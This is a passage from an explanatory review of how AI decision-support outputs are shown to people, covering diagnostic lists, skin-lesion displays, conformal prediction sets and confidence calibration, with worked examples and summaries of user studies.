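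If the differences in the table are real, the list would start to help overall once it contained the right diagnosis in a little over 40% of cases. If it did so in 90% of cases and physicians used it the same way, they would gain between nine and ten percentage points. At the hospital that supplied the cases, the software was close to the break-even point. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports that the top ten contained the final diagnosis for 45.1% of 381 patients, and for fewer than 30% of those with uncommon diseases or atypical symptoms. Doctors probably most want help with such patients, for whom this list would have been more likely to mislead than to help.

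In a second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), Harada and colleagues measured what share of the diagnoses physicians wrote down were among the AI's ten. The share was 70.2% for physicians who saw the list and 55.1% for those who didn't. The gap was about ten percentage points for the diagnosis physicians put first and about 18 for their second and third choices, so the list had more influence on the alternatives they considered than on their leading diagnosis.

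That could be useful, because a doctor who has written down a second possibility may test for it. But when the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who had seen it still matched one of its entries. Most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the more experienced doctors said they formed their own ideas first. Interns gave only wrong diagnoses from the list in 25.0% of cases, compared with 9.4% for attending physicians.

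*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) examined a much larger set of cases: 102,059 consultations at K Health, an American company that runs a virtual clinic. Software interviewed each patient and gave the clinician a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of cases and the top-ranked one in 60.9%.

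Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* that these figures don't measure accuracy, because the clinicians had seen the list before they decided. The figures also don't measure the effect of order. Clinicians may have chosen the top diagnosis because it came first or because it was right, and only a trial that changed the order could separate the two explanations. The lists were also short, with a median of two diagnoses and a maximum of five.

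Clinicians seem to have done more than accept the first diagnosis on the list. They chose it for 91.4% of patients with burning urination but for only 39.1% of those with a sore throat, which has several common causes that are hard to distinguish remotely. Zeltzer and colleagues, most of whom worked for K Health, also asked three clinicians to diagnose 220 of the cases without seeing the list or the original decision. The three clinicians reached a consensus in 128 cases, and their diagnosis was on the AI's list every time. This is good evidence for the list in straightforward cases. The other 92 were probably harder cases, where the order of the list could have influenced a clinician most.

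More recent AI assistance has had better results than the Japanese list. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which physicians named the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. The assistant worked during the consultation, so a ranked list may not explain all of the difference.

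### Three ways to show one skin lesion

Most trials compare a display with no display, but in 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues compared several displays of a classifier's output. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in a review of 12 studies. None of the other 11 examined how different displays affect doctors. Tschandl's 302 participants, mostly dermatologists and trainees, came from 41 countries. They assigned magnified images of skin lesions to one of seven categories, first without help and then with one type of support. The AI support was a probability for each category, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images.

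These displays can present the same lesion quite differently. Suppose the classifier gives 40% to a harmless mole, 30% to melanoma, 25% to basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and 5% to other harmless conditions.

| Display | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Probability for each category | Mole 40%, melanoma 30%, basal cell carcinoma 25%, others 5% |
| Probability of malignancy | 55% |
| Similar images | Photos of earlier lesions that resemble this one |

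The first display puts a harmless condition at the top, although the two cancers together are more likely. A doctor who reads only the first line may send the patient home. The malignancy figure prevents that mistake but doesn't show which cancer to suspect, and the two need different treatment. The doctor can compare the photos with the lesion, as a doctor should on Ihde's account, but still has to judge how likely each diagnosis is.

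In Tschandl's study, clinicians with AI support were more accurate than clinicians or the AI alone. Krakowski and colleagues also pooled results from several studies, grouped by the question participants had to answer. When clinicians only had to say whether a lesion was malignant, AI support raised the share of cancers they caught from 73.0% to 84.2%, but hardly changed the share of harmless lesions they recognised as harmless. When they had to name the most likely diagnosis, the share of cancers they caught rose from 73.3% to 81.2%, and the share of harmless lesions they recognised rose from 81.4% to 88.8%. Naming the harmless condition may make it easier to rule out cancer, but the two sets of studies also used different images, doctors and software, which could explain the difference.

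Later work has concentrated more on improving models than on improving displays. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), Yan, Yu and colleagues, including Tschandl, trained a model called PanDerm on more than two million skin images. Its support improved clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer by 11%, and improved differential diagnosis across 128 conditions by 16.5% among health workers who were not dermatologists.

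### Shuffling, hiding scores and shortening

Some fingerprint specialists want laboratories to shuffle candidates and remove their scores, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest the same for face searches. Laboratories would have to make both changes, since anyone who can see the scores can reconstruct the order.

Shuffling a candidate list discards information, because most successful fingerprint searches have the match at the top. Suppose that an examiner recognises a true match 80% of the time with a careful look and 60% with a quick one, and has time for only one careful look per list of ten. If the software puts the match first in 70% of the lists that contain it, an examiner who looks carefully at the first candidate and quickly at the rest will find 74% of matches. After shuffling, the match comes first only one time in ten, and the same examiner finds 62%. An examiner with time to look carefully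 at every candidate finds 80% either way. Shuffling therefore loses more matches when examiners are short of time. Dror and Wertheim did not recommend it on the basis of their own results, and wanted research on whether the ranking does more good than harm.

The case for shuffling is strongest when an examiner's opinion will serve as separate evidence in court. If the ranking has influenced the examiner, a jury may count the software's output twice, once as a search result and again as expert opinion. Stewart and Kukucka even argue that a right decision has no value if it stems from irrelevant information. That is convincing for a criminal record, which has no bearing on whether two faces match, but less so for a similarity score, which comes from the faces themselves. A doctor or a mushroom picker mainly needs the right answer and has little reason to give up a ranking that is usually correct.

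Removing scores prevents people from reading 98 as a 98% chance, but it also hides how far apart the candidates are, as in a plant app that lists matches without percentages. Software could instead reveal the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision, so that the reviewer still sees them and any change of mind is visible. There is less reason to show personal details, which shifted participants' choices in the Towson study but gave no information about the faces.

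The evidence for shortening lists is strongest for face searches, where lists of 100 clearly did harm and good algorithms leave few matches below the top ten. But most of White's participants failed even with a list of eight, and shortening doesn't help when the right person isn't in the database. For such cases, Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding reviewers that the person may be absent. They also propose adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as people who had died before the crime. Picking one of these faces would be an obvious mistake, so police could measure error rates in real searches, though this would make the list longer.

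A fixed cut-off also shows the same number of candidates in every case, although a clear photo may need one and a poor photo ten. Prediction sets address this by varying the number shown. A fixed cut-off also removes lower candidates regardless of what they are. In the invented lesion example, showing only the top diagnosis would hide both cancers. A mushroom app that normally shows three names can make an exception and show the fourth if it is poisonous.

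## Prediction sets, whose length shows how unsure the system is

The designers of a prediction set decide in advance how often it may leave out the true label, and let its length vary. They usually build the set with conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. The method works with any trained classifier without retraining, but it needs some extra cases with known answers.

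### Building a set

Suppose the makers of the mushroom app accept that the list will omit the true species 10% of the time. They collect 19 calibration photos, which played no part in training and whose species experts have confirmed. They then take four steps:

1. They run the classifier on each photo and note the score of the true species.
2. They subtract that score from one. The result is the photo's nonconformity value, which is high when the classifier gave the true species a low score.
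3. They sort the values from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold. Here *n* is the number of calibration photos, *α* is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 photos and a 10% error rate, 20 × 0.9 gives the 18th smallest value.
4. For each new photo, they list every label whose own nonconformity value is no higher than the threshold.

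If the 18th smallest value is 0.80, every label with a score of at least 0.20 enters the set.

| New photo | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| The walker's mushroom | 0.48, 0.27, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 | A and B |
| A clear photo | 0.93, with 0.07 shared among the rest | One label |
| A blurred photo | 0.30, 0.26, 0.22, 0.12, 0.10 | Three labels |

The walker now sees the poisonous species B as well as A.

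The method works because, if the new photo is of the same kind as the 19 others, its nonconformity value is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places among theirs. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the true species is in the set 18 times out of 20. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new photo. With only ten calibration photos, an engineer who forgot it would take the ninth smallest value and get a coverage of 9 in 11, or 82%. With the "+ 1", the engineer would take the tenth value and get 91%.

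The length of a set also depends on the error rate that the designers chose. If they had accepted 25%, the threshold would be the 15th smallest value. If that value were 0.65, a label would need a score of at least 0.35 to be included. The walker would then see only A, and the result would look as certain as the one for the clear photo. The blurred photo would produce an empty set, because none of its labels reaches 0.35. A user who doesn't know the error rate can compare the lengths of two sets from the same app, but can't tell how certain the system is when it shows a single label.

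### What the coverage guarantee promises

In symbols, the guarantee is:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

The coverage guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier will need long sets to achieve it. The guarantee mainly assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistical pattern. Photos from the same users in the same season may come close to meeting this assumption. If the engineers calibrated on summer photos from Germany and the walker is in Oregon in November, the assumption fails and the true coverage could be much lower than 90%.

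Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all the photos the app might see and all the calibration photos the engineers might have drawn. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that researchers sometimes wrongly describe this average as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. If the invented scores are calibrated, the mushroom's set contains the true species with a probability of 0.48 + 0.27, or 75%, compared with 78% for the blurred photo and 93% for the clear one. An app could reach 90% overall because most of its photos are clear, but a walker who read "90% certain to be A or B" would be too confident about this mushroom.

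Coverage can also be too low for a whole group. If one photo in five shows a rare fungus, and sets contain the true species for 97% of photos of common fungi but only 62% of photos of rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they define in advance, but this takes more data. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual photo without assumptions about how the data arise.

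An app's real coverage also depends on which photos are used to calibrate it. With 19 photos, coverage would typically be six or seven percentage points above or below 90%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of photos, so about 2,000 would bring it below one point.

### The adaptive variant RAPS

The basic rule judges each label by its own score. If the scores are accurate, this gives the shortest sets on average for a given coverage, but it can serve difficult photos badly. In 2021 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a variant called regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which adds up the scores from the top of the list downwards. A label enters the set if:

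*ρ* + *u* × *p* + *λ* × max(0, *r* − *k*) ≤ threshold

Here *ρ* is the total score of all the labels ranked above this one, *p* is the label's own score and *r* is its rank. The number *u* is a random draw between 0 and 1 that keeps coverage from overshooting the target, but the same photo may get a slightly different set each time. The last term is a penalty of *λ* for every place beyond rank *k*, which discourages long sets.

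The table applies the rule to the mushroom, with *u* fixed at 1, *λ* at 0.1, *k* at 2 and the threshold at 0.96.

| Label | Running total | Penalty | Sum | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | Yes |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| C | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.97 | No |
| D | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 | No |
| E | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 | No |

Without the penalty, the same threshold would admit A, B, C and D. Engineers calculate the threshold with the penalty already in place, so the guarantee still holds. In both main experiments on how people use prediction sets, participants saw sets built with RAPS.

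### A thousand labels and damaged images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online and divided them into four equal groups. The first group had no help, the second saw the classifier's top label with its score, the third saw the top ten labels with their scores, and the fourth saw a prediction set ordered by score but without the scores shown. Everyone labelled 16 images using a searchable tree of 1,000 possible labels and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

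Four of the 16 images were ordinary. The other 12 were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images used to train and calibrate the system, because the researchers had severely blurred them or covered them with artificial snow or frost. The researchers also divided all the images into easy and hard, according to how well the classifier's scores matched the truth.

| Images | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
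|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, short sets (8 labels on average) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, shorter sets (30 labels) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Damaged, hard, longer sets (91 labels) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the damaged images, people's estimated accuracy was about ten percentage points lower with prediction sets than with a single label when the image was easy, and about 19 points higher when it was hard. Sets would therefore give higher accuracy overall once slightly more than a third of such images were hard. Across the whole experiment, where half the images were hard, estimated accuracy was 66% with sets, 64% with ten labels, 63% with one label and 41% with no help.

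The sets helped on hard damaged images because they grew longer. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to damaged images, but the sets became long enough to contain the true label for 90% of the hard ones in the experiment. The top ten labels included it for 60% of the images in the third row of the table and 20% of those in the fourth. But a set of 91 labels is tiring to search, and people found the right answer only about half the time. On hard ordinary images, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average length rose from 8 labels to about 52.

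On the hardest damaged images, people who saw no predictions got 52.2% right, slightly more than people who saw prediction sets and far more than people who saw one label or ten. In the other group of hard damaged images, the top label was always wrong, and people who saw it got 16.9% right, compared with 23.6% for people who saw no predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions when a system would need a very long set.

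At the end, participants said how much they would pay to keep their display for another 16 images. On average, they offered $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.78 for the set. The displays had raised average earnings by 86 to 98 cents, with the set at the upper end. People overvalued all three and showed no sign of noticing which had helped them most.

### Short sets and a few labels

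Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. In each of three tasks, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a prediction set. To keep coverage equal, the researchers measured how often the top three labels included the correct one and built the prediction sets with the same error rate.

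| Task | Coverage stated to users | Average set length | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object seen for 0.22 seconds | 94% | 1.68 | 83.3% |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 92% | 2.49 | 67.2% |
| Say what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to | 98% | 1.82 | 91.1% |

People were more accurate with sets than with lists of three in all three tasks, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists. Sets did not make them consistently faster.

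Most of the benefit came from sets with one label. When the researchers used a cruder version of the method in the emotion task, the average set length rose to 2.77 labels and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but they saw fewer single-label sets. In the object task, a stronger classifier helped people who saw sets much more than people who saw lists, because it produced more single-label sets while the lists always had three entries.

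This result should be interpreted cautiously because neither display showed scores or which label the classifier ranked first. Someone who picked at random from unordered sets of three labels that contained the correct one 95% of the time would be right in about 32% of cases, while someone who copied the label in a set of one would be right whenever that label was correct. The experiment had no group that saw only the top label. In two of the three tasks, the classifier alone was more accurate than people with any of the displays, so people would have done better in those tasks by always following its top label.

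The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cresswell and colleagues compared sets of one to three labels with a fixed list that hid the ranking. Their cases were similar to those used to calibrate the system and had at most 20 possible answers. Zhang and colleagues compared sets that could run to dozens of labels with displays that showed the ranking and the scores. Most of their images were damaged, and there were 1,000 possible answers. Both studies found that people do better with short sets than with long ones. Cresswell and colleagues' results support replacing an unordered fixed list with a set when the sets are short, while Zhang and colleagues' results give little reason to replace a good single answer on easy cases.

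Sets may also affect how much people rely on the system. In the object task, people given sets chose from them 95% of the time, close to the 94% coverage they had read about, while people given lists chose from them 97% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people can tell from the varying length of the sets when to trust the suggestions. But the difference was small, and it disappeared in the third task.

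### Making people choose from the set

In both experiments, people could reject everything in the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested what happens when they can't. The 2,751 participants identified noisy photos of things such as bears, boats and clocks, with 16 possible labels. Some had to pick a label from the set, while others could also choose "Other" and name something else. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8%.

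People who had to pick an answer from the prediction set were more accurate than people who could also pick one outside it, at all error rates that a designer might reasonably choose. Going outside the set helps only when the set lacks the right answer. Participants who were free to do so found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. That comparison doesn't fully explain the result, because some of those wrong answers were also in the set, so the requirement would not have prevented them.

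When users must choose from the set, the error rate becomes a practical design decision. A high error rate produces short sets that are easy to choose from but often exclude the right label, which guarantees a wrong answer. A low rate produces long sets that rarely exclude it but give little help. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez propose finding the best rate by experiment. To save effort, they assume that a person who picks the right label from one set would also have picked it from any shorter set that contained it. A shorter set without it would have forced a wrong answer, so they can infer from one answer what would have happened at several other error rates. Nobody can verify the assumption for an individual, but on average people did choose better from shorter sets, except when the photos were so easy to label that length hardly mattered.

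Requiring users to choose from the prediction set can cause errors. If the mushroom is really C and the walker recognises it, an app that accepts only A or B makes the walker record a wrong answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. Such cases would also lower relative self-reliance (RSR).

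Under the assumption about shorter sets, a prediction set does harm only when it omits the correct answer and the person would have been right without help. Suppose the set omits the correct answer for 10 of 100 photos, and people would have got four of those 10 right on their own. The harm is then 4%. Designers can easily estimate this harm from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

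A weaker assumption, which researchers can test, is that shorter sets help on average but may hurt some people. The harm could then be larger. In the example, people working alone get 24 photos wrong, and the set contains the right answer for 18 of them. Gains on those 18 could hide as many losses on other photos, so the harm could be anywhere from 4% to 22%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range is often this wide in real data.

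They also found that every forced-choice system did some harm unless its sets contained all the labels. When they limited harm to 1% of cases, the most accurate setting exceeded the limit. This creates a dilemma for hospitals, because a rule that increases the number of correct diagnoses also makes some doctors record a wrong diagnosis for a patient they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Letting doctors choose a diagnosis outside the set, and asking them for a reason when they do, might retain part of the gain in accuracy, but neither study tested that.

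### From a set to a decision

Suppose the set contains A and B and the coverage is 90%. The walker still has to decide whether to eat the mushroom. Hullman and colleagues argue that the guarantee doesn't tell people how to make such a decision. Under decision theory, a person should choose the action with the lowest expected loss, and calculating that loss requires the probability of each possibility. Calibrated probabilities provide this, but a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely.

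People could fill the gap in several ways. Suppose that before opening the app, the walker thought there was a 50% chance of A, a 10% chance of B and a 40% chance of something else.

| How the walker uses the set {A, B} | Resulting chance of B |
|---|---|
| Divides belief equally among the labels in the set | 50% |
| Gives the set 90% and divides it according to earlier beliefs | 15% |
| Prepares for the worst label in the set | No figure needed |

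The classifier gave B a score of 27%, which neither of the first two methods recovers. The second looks careful but misapplies the average coverage to this particular set. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment described using the set both to check an answer they already had in mind and to narrow down the options, so different people looking at the same display probably reason differently.

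The third method has a theoretical justification. Shayan Kiyani and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone who knows only the set and its coverage, and wants the best protection against bad outcomes, should choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. The walker should therefore throw the mushroom away. This is good advice for wild food, but a dermatologist who followed the same rule would have to treat a lesion as a possible melanoma whenever melanoma was in the set, even if melanoma had barely qualified, and many patients would have unnecessary biopsies.

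Hullman and colleagues raise a further difficulty when the user knows something that the classifier doesn't. A doctor may have heard that a mole changed shape last month. The engineers calculated coverage without that information, so it no longer describes the doctor's situation. A calibrated probability has the same weakness. Someone who already knew exactly how appearance relates to diagnosis would learn nothing from a set. Sets are useful to people with partial knowledge, but there is little theoretical guidance on how they should combine that knowledge with the set.

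The argument is correct as far as it goes, but it is a stronger objection to showing a set alone than to using sets at all, since a display could show both the set and the scores. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that people may not use probabilities ideally either, so a display that is worse in theory could still lead to better decisions. For some tasks, people can also use a set without any calculation. Clinicians whom Charles Lu and colleagues interviewed in 2022 described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on whether a particular condition is in the set.

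### Sets that person and machine build together

Newer methods start from the user's knowledge instead of adding it at the end. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the person first proposes a set of labels, and an algorithm then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that the person missed. Designers set how often the algorithm may remove a true label that the person included, and how often it must add a true label that the person left out.

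The best solution uses two thresholds, a lenient one for labels that the person proposed and a strict one for all others. Suppose a proposed label stays if it scores at least 0.10, and any other label needs at least 0.40 to enter. If the walker proposes B and E for the mushroom, B stays because it scores 0.27, E drops out at 0.05, and A enters at 0.48, so the final set is A and B. Engineers calculate each threshold as in ordinary conformal prediction, the lenient one from calibration cases where people had proposed the true label and the strict one from cases where they had not.

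| Test | Person's set: coverage, length | Joint set: coverage, length | Machine's set: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy photos | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Patient records with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Patient records with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

The rise in coverage follows almost automatically from the targets. For the noisy photos, the algorithm had to keep 95% of the true labels that people had included and recover 70% of those they had missed. People had included 80% of the true labels, so meeting both targets gives 90% coverage (0.95 × 80 + 0.70 × 20). The length of the sets is more interesting, because the joint sets were shorter than the machine's own sets at similar coverage, so the person's proposal had contributed something. With the weaker of the two language models, the joint sets were longer than the person's.

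However, no one used the system in these tests. For the photos, Noorani and colleagues used the labels that several earlier volunteers had chosen most often, which may be better than one person's proposal. The patient records were synthetic, and a rule-based program produced the "human" diagnoses. The tests show that the method can combine two sources of information, but not that doctors would propose useful sets or make better decisions with the result.

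Real users would also change their behaviour. A doctor who learns that the algorithm usually supplies missing diagnoses may start to propose fewer, and the new cases will then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration cases. To handle this, the researchers adjust the thresholds after each case. If the target is to lose 5% of the true labels that people propose, each true label lost loosens the threshold by 0.095 and each one kept tightens it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where one is lost for every 19 kept.

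*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a conversation, in which the person and a language model exchange messages and revised sets until the person decides to stop. With several rounds, it is less clear when the person counts as having had the right answer. Mentioning it once might be enough, or they might have to include it in two successive rounds. Users choose the rule, and the algorithm keeps the rate of violations near the chosen limit without assumptions about how people behave.

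Noorani and colleagues tested this with simulated medical conversations and with online workers who solved picture puzzles. The violation rates stayed at their targets, and tightening or loosening the limits changed the accuracy of people's answers predictably. But the algorithm needs the right answer after each case to adjust its thresholds. A hospital may get that answer from a biopsy within days, while a mushroom app would get it only for the few finds that an expert later examines.

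## Showing confidence in numbers, words and pictures

A designer who shows one answer can put a measure of confidence beside it, such as "70%", "7 out of 10", a green band or the words "I'm fairly sure". The measure should be calibrated, so that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. It should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and users should understand what it refers to. Even then, it won't improve their decisions unless it adds to what they already know about the case. Few displays meet all of these conditions, and in several experiments confidence displays changed people's trust without making their answers more accurate.

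### Calibration error

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a system's answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. Then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, confₘ is their average confidence and accₘ is the share that are right. Suppose a plant app gives 100 answers:

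| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |

The ECE is 10 points, or 0.10. Across all answers, the app's average stated confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 73%. This gap is only eight points because underconfidence in the first bin partly offsets overconfidence in the others. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that ECE ignores the direction of each gap. A user who knows only the ECE can't tell whether to adjust the app's confidence figures up or down.

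Confidence scores can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This happens if a plant app is right 83% of the time and prints "83%" beside every name. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well scores separate the two, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers have scores of 90, 80 and 60 and two wrong ones have 70 and 50, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The plant app has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair is a tie.

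*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a language model with a middling AUC and well-calibrated confidence that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce this to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, its developers would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, they would lose at least 38 right ones to remove about 23 wrong ones. One method of estimating a language model's confidence had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, which is well above chance but leaves many errors with high confidence scores.

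### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a well-calibrated confidence figure. They asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants gave their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. Some also read how many times out of ten the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one".

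Without the confidence figure, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence, but with it they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. The pattern held even for participants who couldn't see the model's prediction when deciding whether to hand it the case. The figure therefore had its intended effect on switching, but final accuracy did not measurably improve.

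The likely reason is that people and the model found the same cases difficult. Suppose the model is 55% sure of one of two answers. If a person is right 65% of the time on such cases, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the person will be right in about 60% of their disagreements and should overrule the model. If the person's accuracy on those cases drops to 52%, the model will be right in about 53% of disagreements, and the person should follow it despite its low confidence. Participants were right 65% of the time overall, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so seeing the confidence figure could change few of their answers.

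Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most useful fact, and telling these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference to trust or final accuracy. Each of the eight conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

The experiment also gave participants only two choices. A walker who sees "48%" can take another photo, ask an expert or throw the mushroom away. A low figure can be a good reason to do any of these, even if it doesn't help the walker identify the species. Experiments that score only the final label can't measure this benefit.

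People don't always respond to confidence as strongly as these participants did. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI systems answering questions together, the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and its influence depended on how good the accompanying explanation was. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were also more confident in their own decisions when the system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

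### Figures that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied a system's confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. They asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, then saw the system's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and as a pointer on a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

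Most people did not notice that the system's confidence did not match its accuracy. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident system recognised it as underconfident, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident system recognised it as overconfident. Most of the others thought the confidence was about right. They had practised on ten photos without learning the correct answers, so they could compare the system only with their own guesses.

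In a second experiment, another 126 people read whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned the right answer after each practice photo and the system's overall accuracy at the end of practice.

| System's average confidence | Advice adopted, users not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
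| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

A ten-point error in the system's stated confidence, in either direction, lowered users' accuracy by about five points. Telling users about the error helped about three-quarters of them recognise it but did not measurably improve their results. Users of the overconfident system followed its wrong advice less often (the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%), but they also rejected more of its correct advice.

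When users were warned that the system was overconfident, they trusted its predictions less, although someone who knows that a system overstates its confidence by ten points could in principle just subtract ten. Their average trust rating fell from 5.2 to 4.4, even though the system was equally accurate in both experiments. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example was a system that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because trust also fell among users of the underconfident system, who read about a system that claims 70% and is right 90% of the time. Designers would do better to correct the confidence figures before users see them.

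A correction may not hold when the cases change. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a system that had performed well on the public collection of X-rays from which its training images came. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of fingers, hands and arms from an Australian hospital. Of the four cases illustrated in the paper, the one with the highest confidence figure was wrong. The system reported no abnormality, with 99.3% confidence, when there was one. The other wrong diagnosis had a confidence figure of 65.2%, and the two right ones had 83.6% and 97.0%.

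Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three examinations unaided, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the system, and then with the system's diagnosis and percentage.

| System's diagnosis | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy after diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| All examinations | 52.2% | 60.6% |

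Students lost 9.6 points when the system was wrong, and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. These losses can't be attributed to the percentage, because no group saw the diagnosis without it. The researchers also don't report separately how people responded to the 99.3% case. The study does show that a system can report near-certainty in a wrong diagnosis on images from a new hospital, and that a poor system can still raise average accuracy when its users are struggling. Many participants viewed the X-rays on phones or home computers, which probably made them less accurate than they would be at work.

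### Asking doctors to judge the system

If a system has no reliable figure to show, a designer could ask users to estimate its reliability. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 case histories, each with a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in ten of the cases. Half of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

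The question did not help. Physicians who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their judgements of the list explain why:

| | Physician thought the diagnosis was on the list | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| It was on the list | 87 | 13 |
| It was not on the list | 64 | 36 |

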